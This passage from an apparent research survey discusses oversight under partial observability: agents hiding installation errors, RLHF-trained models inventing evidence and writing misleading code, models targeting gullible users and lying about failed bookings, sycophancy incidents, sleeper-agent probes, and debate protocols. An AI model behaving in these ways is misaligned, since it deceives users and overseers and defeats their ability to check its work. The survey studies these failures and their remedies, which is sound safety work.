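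Without the assumption about successes, the same equation has many other solutions. For example, a quiet success could be worth 0 and a hidden failure 7.5. The user's choices would be identical, but hiding would seem worth 0.4 × 7.5 = 3, so the agent would learn to hide. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. Ignoring an added constant, the user's choices cannot distinguish two return functions if their difference averages to zero under her belief for every log she could see. In the paper's notation, the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the matrix of her beliefs and **Γ** turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole histories.

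More data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. According to an exchange in a LessWrong discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the user's choices already reveal how she values each log, and knowing those values exactly would still not solve the problem.

In the CUDA example, the log shows the same confirmation whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the user's feedback reveals only an average value for the two kinds of success. Even an algorithm with a perfect model of her beliefs could assign a huge reward to success with the errors switched off, and so teach the agent to switch them off. The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with the corrected version in four simulated cases, two for each example. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three cases, but the researchers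 attributed one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, such as "the code is valid" or "the code has a vulnerability", because a real user does not hold a probability for every possible history of a computer. A history has each feature to some degree, and the user attaches a value to each feature. Her rating of an observation is the sum of these values, each weighted by the degree to which she believes the history has that feature. The true return is the same sum with the actual degrees as weights.

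The true return can be recovered if the features of every possible history are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed she saw in some set of observations. Lang and Forré call a belief model that meets this condition complete. In their example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code. One has a vulnerability that she misses, and she does not believe that any of the others has one. Her ratings therefore contain no information about how she values vulnerabilities, and the algorithm could infer that she likes them. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that she notices removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the first one.

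This requirement is much weaker than requiring that the overseer never be fooled. She needs to recognize each kind of problem some of the time, and the algorithm needs to know what she believed when she missed it. The first condition may fail in the cases that motivate ELK, where some attacks depend on physics that no person knows. Known regularities in what she values can make up for some missing observations, as the assumption about successes did above.

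The second condition is demanding because the inference can be sensitive to small errors in the assumed beliefs. If the algorithm assumes that the user takes a clean log to mean an 87% chance of success, when she actually takes it to mean 90%, it values a hidden failure at about −0.92 instead of −1.5. Hiding then seems worth 0.23 and full logging 0.2, so the agent learns to hide. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that there is no ambiguity. The size of the effect depends on the situation, and it is large here because she gives a hidden failure only a 10% chance, so her rating contains little information about how much she minds one.

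Nobody has a precise description of an evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré show that a model gives the right answer as long as it is complete and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can.

They suggest building one from two large AI models. The first reads the full history, and the second reads what the human saw and interprets it as she would. The algorithm fits weights that predict her ratings from the second model's internal state, then applies the same weights to the first model's internal state. The second model could be the first one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. If the human's only problem is missing information, it may be enough to show the first model only what she saw.

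Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it. They worry, among other things, that a prompted model may give human-like answers while its internal state still represents its own knowledge. The weights would then link her approval to the wrong thing. In ELK terms, the second model is a human simulator built on purpose, so that the algorithm can correct for the person's mistakes.

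The user could also ask the agent what happened, and Lang and colleagues point to ELK as the problem of making the answer trustworthy. "Did the installation succeed?" is a narrow question, so a direct translator's answer would remove both errors, while a human simulator's would remove neither.

### When the agent changes how she reads a log

In both papers, the agent influences the user only through what she observes. Lang and colleagues describe her as stateless, so reading one log has no effect on how she reads the next. They also assume that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They mention, but do not analyze, an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. The theory therefore covers a camera with a picture over its lens and a log with its errors hidden, but not an agent that talks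 the user into trusting clean logs.

One could reply that the formula already allows for some persuasion, because B(*s*′ | *o*) can be any probability distribution, including one that describes a gullible overseer. If the agent's reassurances are part of the environment and she reads them in the log, they are another observation that affects her belief. This reply works for a message whose effect ends with the run. The theorem would still hold, but the correction would require knowing how she would react to every message the agent might compose, including those nobody has tried on her.

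A lasting effect needs a new variable. What follows is an illustration and not a result from either paper. Let *h* be the user's state of mind, which changes as she reads logs and talks to the agent. Both her beliefs and her values may depend on it, so a log is worth

V_h(*o*) = Σ B_h(*s*′ | *o*) × G_h(*s*′).

The algorithm would also need a rule for how *h* changes in response to what the agent says.

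Suppose the agent spends a week truthfully telling the user about its many clean installations, and she comes to believe that a clean log means a 96% chance of success. She still values a hidden failure at −1.5, so a clean log is now worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.9 to her. An algorithm that still assumes 90% solves 0.9 + 0.1 × (hidden failure) = 0.9 and calculates that a hidden failure is worth 0 to her. It then values hiding at 0.6 and full logging at 0.2. The correction, which worked perfectly before, now fails because the agent raised her estimate by six percentage points.

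The algorithm could not fix this by studying her ratings of clean logs more closely. A user who still believes in a 90% chance of success but no longer minds hidden failures would also rate a clean log at 0.9. Unlike the first user, she would not object if an honest reporter told her that the installation had failed. If G_h can change, it is also unclear which version the overestimation error should use, which is the same baseline problem that arose with the inspector who accepted a looser standard.

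More recent work supplies parts of such an extension. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who compare partial paths based on what they think the agent can do next. Someone who wrongly expects the agent to act optimally may prefer a path that only a better agent could finish well. In a human study, priming people's beliefs about the agent's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. This is direct evidence that the way people get from observation to judgment can be changed. However, the experimenters made this change, and we don't yet know how far a trained agent would learn to do the same.

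*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes a setting that resembles the prosecutor's problem in Kamenica and Gentzkow. A sender chooses from a fixed set of evidence, and after each message a receiver states a probability of conviction. Neutral receivers start at 50% and stubborn ones at 10%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the shift in the receiver's belief greatly increased false information, misrepresentation and what the paper calls belief coercion. The rise in misrepresentation suggests that an agent whose reward depends on what another party believes will do more than choose what that party sees, which matters for the theory of partial observability.

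*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) comes closest to measuring *h*. It rewards a persuader for each change in the beliefs of the other party, a language model, and estimates those beliefs from the scores the model gives to possible answers. An algorithm with this kind of access could detect a shift from 90% to 96% and correct for it. With a human overseer, the algorithm would have to ask her, and her answer would depend on the same state of mind that the agent had been manipulating.

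## Models trained on people's approval

Lang and colleagues showed in theory and with simulated users that training on people's choices can favour an agent that only looks good. Testing this with real people is harder because it requires training a model on their approval and then checking that approval against the facts. The best-known attempt found a large effect, but a later examination of its code makes the result much harder to interpret.

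### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after RLHF on two tasks. It studies misleading behaviour that nobody had asked for. Earlier experiments had mostly told a model to deceive, or trained it on rewards designed to be exploited.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

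Wen and colleagues needed an automatic stand-in for human raters during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests. This crude reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

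Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
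|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An evaluator who guessed at random between the two answers would be wrong half the time, so people who read the arguments in the second row did worse than chance.

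Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training.

The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models' answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one often invented something irrelevant or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained one argued consistently, and one evaluator cited its made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote longer, more tangled loops and conditions with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator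 wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to see.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. These models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than they had after training on approval. The training method was the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference.

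### Stories cut off before the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Looking for the reason, they found that the published code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length.

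GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer for 86% to 88% of the examples. A model that guessed at random on those examples and answered all the others correctly would be right at most about 57% of the time. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

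Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the cut-off stories but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

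The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the prompts were too long and had their ends cut off, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens. This may have pushed it towards dense code that people find hard to read, regardless of what it had learned about its readers.

This replication covers only one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators, partly because each run occupied eight large processors for about three days. It undermines the claim that an ordinary training process produced the trained models, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from them.

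Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. They described their models as a "model organism", an example built for study, and said that intention is a matter of degree. A reader commented that later papers had cited the work as a natural example of misalignment, not as a model organism.

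The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since overseers often can't check everything, but it is less convincing about the model being trained. ELK is about a system that knows more than its overseer, but during this training the model usually didn't have the information either. An honest reporter attached to it would have had no hidden answer to reveal, and could have reported little more than that the model was guessing. That would still have been useful to an evaluator facing a confident argument.

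### A probe for a different kind of deception

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had built one to catch "sleeper agents", models that an overlapping team had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded a model's activity when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as the probe. The probe had a 99.3% chance of ranking a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

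Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their RLHF-trained programming model. They replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and searched over training settings and layers. This version still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

One likely reason is that a sleeper agent has two modes, writing sound code in one and flawed code in the other, so its internal activity must differ between them. The RLHF-trained model may have only one mode, in which it writes code that tends to pass simple tests but is sometimes wrong. Its activity need not differ between a program that works and one that doesn't. Another possibility is that the model did represent the errors, but a probe built around questions about being helpful didn't detect that representation. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because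 nobody established whether the model could distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones.

A good score on planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch misleading behaviour that training produced by accident. The replication doesn't affect this point much, because even if the truncated prompts caused some of the errors, the programs were wrong, people accepted them, and the probe missed them.

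### Two users in a hundred

Unlike paid evaluators, users tell the model about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* examines what happens when a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers, led by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They repeatedly let it talk to users simulated by other language models, collected the ratings and trained it on them.

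The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. In the second, users asked for advice about doing something harmful for the first time. In the third, users discussed political opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme ones. In the fourth, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user gave up on it. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

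At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the users independent people who marked such replies down. The rest were "gameable": harmful replies could win their approval, and their background notes contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, the model could tell the two groups apart by other differences between them.

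This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable, developers who read 50 randomly chosen conversations have a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a gameable user. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with this share of gameable users scored the same as it did before training.

The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. The first added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly declined, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material, but the model's scores on the public tests improved. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

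The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but the model could still learn to be consistently harmful from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. A user who decides to stay home because of the weather won't later discover that she has no ticket, as she would after being told falsely that her booking had succeeded.

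No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call some of the simulated feedback unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for example, simulated users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly for it. The results show what training will do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The argument for taking the results seriously is that training would produce harmful replies even if very few users rewarded them.

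### What a model has to know to mislead someone

The results can be explained without assuming that these models know what people will believe and set out to change it. Training strengthens whatever raters happened to reward. If arguments with statistics in them win approval more often, the model will produce more statistics, and it can do this without representing what a reader concludes from them. Deceptive inflation, in Lang and colleagues' sense, doesn't require such a representation either.

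Targeting gameable users comes closer, because the same model responds differently to two people who make almost the same request. But the model could do this by following a rule about words in the prompt, such as "encourage people described like this", without predicting anyone's beliefs. A shop assistant might similarly learn to show expensive watches to people in expensive shoes.

The user-feedback study also had the therapy model write private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often it planned to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This would be good evidence of intent if the written reasoning produced the reply, but models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect how they reach an answer, and this model hadn't reasoned in writing during training. The study suggests that the model had learned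 to find excuses for whatever training had rewarded, and it draws no firm conclusion about intent.

A better test would keep the request the same and change what the person believes or can check. Suppose the model learns that today's evaluator tests programs only with very large numbers. If the model represents what the evaluator will conclude, its errors should move to cases with small numbers, even though no evaluator in training worked this way. If it has only learned habits that please typical evaluators, its errors should stay mostly the same. Neither Wen and colleagues' experiment nor the one with simulated users included such a test.

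In ELK, a reporter can only reveal what the model represents. If a model has learned to mislead people without representing that aim, an honest answer to "Are you trying to change my mind?" may be "No". The owner would learn more by asking "Is this program correct?" or "Will this reader believe something false?", if the model represents the answer. Approval can clearly rise while people's judgments get worse, but this doesn't show whether the model represents anything a reporter could reveal.

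### Approval outside the laboratory

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says that the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but that users widely reported that it agreed with them excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas.

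OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the standing instructions the model receives, and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

This fits the experiments well, but it is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a comparison of training with and without the feedback. The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring. Users noticed within days because the flattery was blatant and reached nearly everyone. A model that behaved this way with only 2% of users would have drawn far fewer complaints, and even those users might not have complained much.

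Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, lead her to value judgments that aren't really her own, or lead her to act against her values. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations. Over 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

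Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

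In most of these cases the user brought the false idea, for example that relatives were spying on her, and the assistant emphatically confirmed it and treated ordinary events as proof. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it as the conversation went on. It is hard to tell how much the assistant changed their beliefs and how much it kept them from questioning the ones they already had.

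The study also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, someone had acted against her own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. The study found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but its method depends on the user recognizing the harm in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted has little reason to complain, just as the inspector who accepted a looser standard had no reason to correct her report. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

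In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received more thumbs-up than average, so a developer who looked only at approval would favor them. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't determine why. Rated conversations are not a random sample, and the people who get the most validation may simply be the ones who like to give ratings. The pattern doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem, but it does suggest that such training would increase the potential for distortion.

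A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage replies that could distort the user's judgment. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to do so.

### Asking again after the purchase

If people approve of bad advice because they can't foresee where it leads, a developer could ask for their judgment later. *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), turns this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their experiments use shopping scenarios much like those in their study of paltering.

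Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and sometimes harmful, so the method simulates them:

1. The assistant advises a user, who may be real or simulated.
2. The user decides what to do, for example which television to buy.
3. A "world model", which can be another language model, simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation.
4. The evaluator sees the outcome and only then rates the assistant.

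Let *s* be the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution, and *z* the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(*s*, *z*) is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts on *z*. Ordinary feedback rewards the foresight value, and the new method rewards the hindsight value:

Foresight value = Σ b(*s* | *z*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

Hindsight value = Σ P(*s*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

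Here b(*s* | *z*) is the customer's belief about the world after the conversation, and P(*s*) is the world model's probability distribution over states of the world. The assistant can influence b(*s* | *z*) by talking to her, but it can't influence P(*s*) that way. Her beliefs still affect the hindsight value through what she decides to buy, as they should, because misleading advice does harm by causing bad decisions.

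Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a customer's requirement. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A flattering assistant convinces her that the chance is 90%, so she buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest assistant tells her that the chance is 20%, so she buys nothing and both values are 0. The flattering assistant therefore scores higher than the honest one under ordinary feedback but lower under hindsight feedback. If the world model's estimate were wrongly 40%, the flattering assistant's hindsight value would still be lower, at −0.2. At 60% it would be higher, but only because of the world model's error, which flattery could not increase.

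Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using a larger Llama model as both the customer and the world model. They scored the true value of each purchase from −1, for an item that failed the customer's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest item that met it. Buying nothing scored 0. With immediate feedback, the shopping version of Llama-2-7b scored 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of customers' decisions was −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value was 0.18. When the small assistant's own model replaced the larger one as the world model, the true value was still 0.12.

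They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned the assistant about products whose features were hidden. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the assistant again and could return the item.

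| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that the two assistants were equally good. But people's first ratings were correlated with the true value of their decisions only for the assistant trained with hindsight. This is strong evidence for the remedy where it applies, because real people made the choices and the researchers knew the facts. However, the setting is very favourable, because the requirement is fixed and clearly stated, and the outcome is immediate and conclusive.

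Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ratings as the evaluator sees further ahead. If she sees *N* steps, the part of the comparison she misses is at most γ^(*N*+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is each step's weight relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if she sees no steps beyond the conversation, about 3.1 for 10 steps and about 0.05 for 50. The proof relies on the assumption that the evaluator's preferences stay the same throughout.

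### What hindsight leaves in place

Hindsight works best against false claims that the outcome exposes. It also works against omissions if the missing fact shows up later. A customer who never heard about a fund's high risks will know about them once she has lost money. The best time for the software user with a hidden installation error to give a rating is when she first tries to run the program.

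Hindsight helps only if the outcome becomes visible. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower afterwards. The filtered booking model, which discouraged travel, could do well under this kind of hindsight. Liang and colleagues also trained some models with "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator all the information about the outcome. That would solve the problem in a simulated shop, but outside a simulation there may be nobody who knows how an untaken trip would have gone.

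The vault's replica diamond raises a harder version of this problem. If the owner can't tell the replica from the real stone, she will still give the plan the highest rating a year later. A world model that shows her the predicted footage will show a diamond on its pedestal, so she still faces the original ELK problem. Hindsight is useful here only if she learns what happened and not just what she would see, which requires an honest reporter.

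Someone whose way of interpreting events has changed may see an outcome clearly and still misjudge it. Among the people Sharma and colleagues found acting on distorted beliefs, most kept those beliefs even after losing money or relationships. People who had sent messages written by the assistant often regretted it, sometimes immediately. Ratings collected later would have penalized the assistant for the messages, but the people who acted on distorted beliefs, a group more than twice as large, might have rewarded it.

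The most difficult case is when the assistant changes what the customer values. Suppose it persuades her that nobody needs 8K, and she buys a cheaper 4K set. The set is what she expected, and a year later she is delighted with it. The purchase scores 1 by her new preferences but −1 by her original requirement. The shopping experiments couldn't produce this result because the researchers had assigned the requirements and scored every decision by them.

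A developer could do the same with real users by recording what they want before the conversation and scoring the outcome against that. But like the standard the inspector wrote down in advance, this record makes no allowance for good arguments that change what a user wants. The scoring would penalize an assistant that correctly pointed out that the two screens look identical from the customer's sofa.

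## Two AI advocates before a human judge

A rater who waits for the outcome can correct her mistakes only after she has acted on them. Debate is meant to help her before she decides, by adding a second AI system that is rewarded for beating the first.

Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything. Their own proposal offers no protection against this, so they rely on debate, or on a related method called amplification. Without that protection, the vault's owner might be unable to label even simple training examples for a reporter. They also say that researchers have not fully specified these methods and may never find a safe way to use them. They assume the best about the methods in order to study what would still be unsolved, so evidence that the protection works has to come from other research.

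### How a debate works

Suppose the owner has to decide whether a plan will keep the diamond safe. One AI system argues that it will, and another argues that it won't.

1. Each system states its answer and the claims that support it.
2. Each attacks the other's claims and points out what the other has omitted.
3. They choose one disputed claim and debate that in the same way.
4. When the disputed claim is small enough for the owner to check, she decides who is right about it. The winner gains what the loser loses.

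*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

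If every claim splits into two smaller ones, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to one of about a million small claims, and the owner checks only that one. A false answer must rest on a false claim at every level, so an opponent who can always find that claim will win.

Debate should counter selective reporting because each side gains by revealing what the other left out. In the earlier example, five true facts chosen by one side could move the owner far from her initial 90% confidence in a plan. If she also hears five equally strong facts from the other side, the two sets cancel out and she returns to 90%. This removes the bias, but the owner learns something only if the honest side has stronger facts.

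The rules also have to deal with true statements that mislead. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people in 2020 and found that a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together implied something misleading. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything said in that round, so the honest debater could dispute the implication itself. They also saved a copy of each debater when it made a statement, so the opponent could question that copy later. This made ambiguous phrases harder to exploit.

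Amplification also breaks a question into parts. A person gives the parts to AI assistants, who may divide them further, and then combines their answers. A new assistant is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. Amplification builds its answer from every part, while a debate examines only the part that somebody disputes. Both methods need a person who can judge the smallest parts correctly.

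Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent that person as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question. Like the stateless user in Lang and colleagues' model, she has no moods and no memory of earlier speeches. Their protocol makes this assumption somewhat more realistic by asking for her judgment only at the end, on one small piece of the argument. But someone could still bribe her or change her standards outside the debate. If the vault's assistant has already convinced her that a well-insured diamond is a safe one, both debaters will do best by arguing to that standard rather than questioning it.

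### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem that their new rules did not fix. In debates about physics, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that a fast test can show is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and some encryption depends on how difficult that is. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might convince her that the test is much easier to verify. They found no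 such difference in their physics questions.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaws are. It picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. Since the debater doesn't know which sub-claims are false, an opponent with the same abilities may not know either.

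Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the owner thinks it equally likely that all of them are correct or that exactly one is false. If she checks 100 at random and finds nothing wrong, her confidence in the argument rises only from 50% to about 53%. To reach 95%, she would have to check about 950, so the debate would save her almost no work.

A dishonest debater can use the same uncertainty against a sound argument by insisting that a long case must contain a mistake. This resembles the danger in the ARC footnote, since the debater can leave the owner uncertain without refuting anything. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' probabilities for a small claim differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. They expect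 the problem to limit amplification too.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover gives an answer and divides its argument into sub-claims. The estimator only has to assign each sub-claim a probability of being true, so it can express uncertainty about where the flaw is. The prover then picks a sub-claim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. The next round deals with that sub-claim.

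The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The early rounds compare each estimate with the value implied by the estimator's next probabilities, and the last round compares the estimate with a human judgment. The prover also receives a reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random from the estimator's opening probabilities.

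Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can consistently rate the conclusion as false and assign each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks will probably be true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims, the next error is at most 0.01. The prover gains very little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator's low estimate for the conclusion stands.

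Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average without vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the correct answer to every sub-claim in its argument and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

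For example, suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 sub-claims being true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each sub-claim could add up to certainty that the conclusion fails.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is cautious if the owner can keep the diamond where it is, but less so if she urgently needs a new plan. Each extra sub-claim per round also multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1, is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1/4,096, so training might have to detect a very small advantage.

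Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier preprint's main theorem. The corrected result is an advance on a problem that had seemed unsolvable, but it covers only some arguments and still assumes a reliable human judge.

### What happened with real judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how well people judge such debates. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read and the judge could not. Each debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, the judge questioned a single model, called a consultant, which argued for a wrong answer half the time.

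In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The AI systems received reference sources to cite, and the judges had to weigh those citations against what they already believed.

| Study | What the AI systems had and the judges lacked | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with a debate |
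|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The whole story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources on COVID-19 | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |

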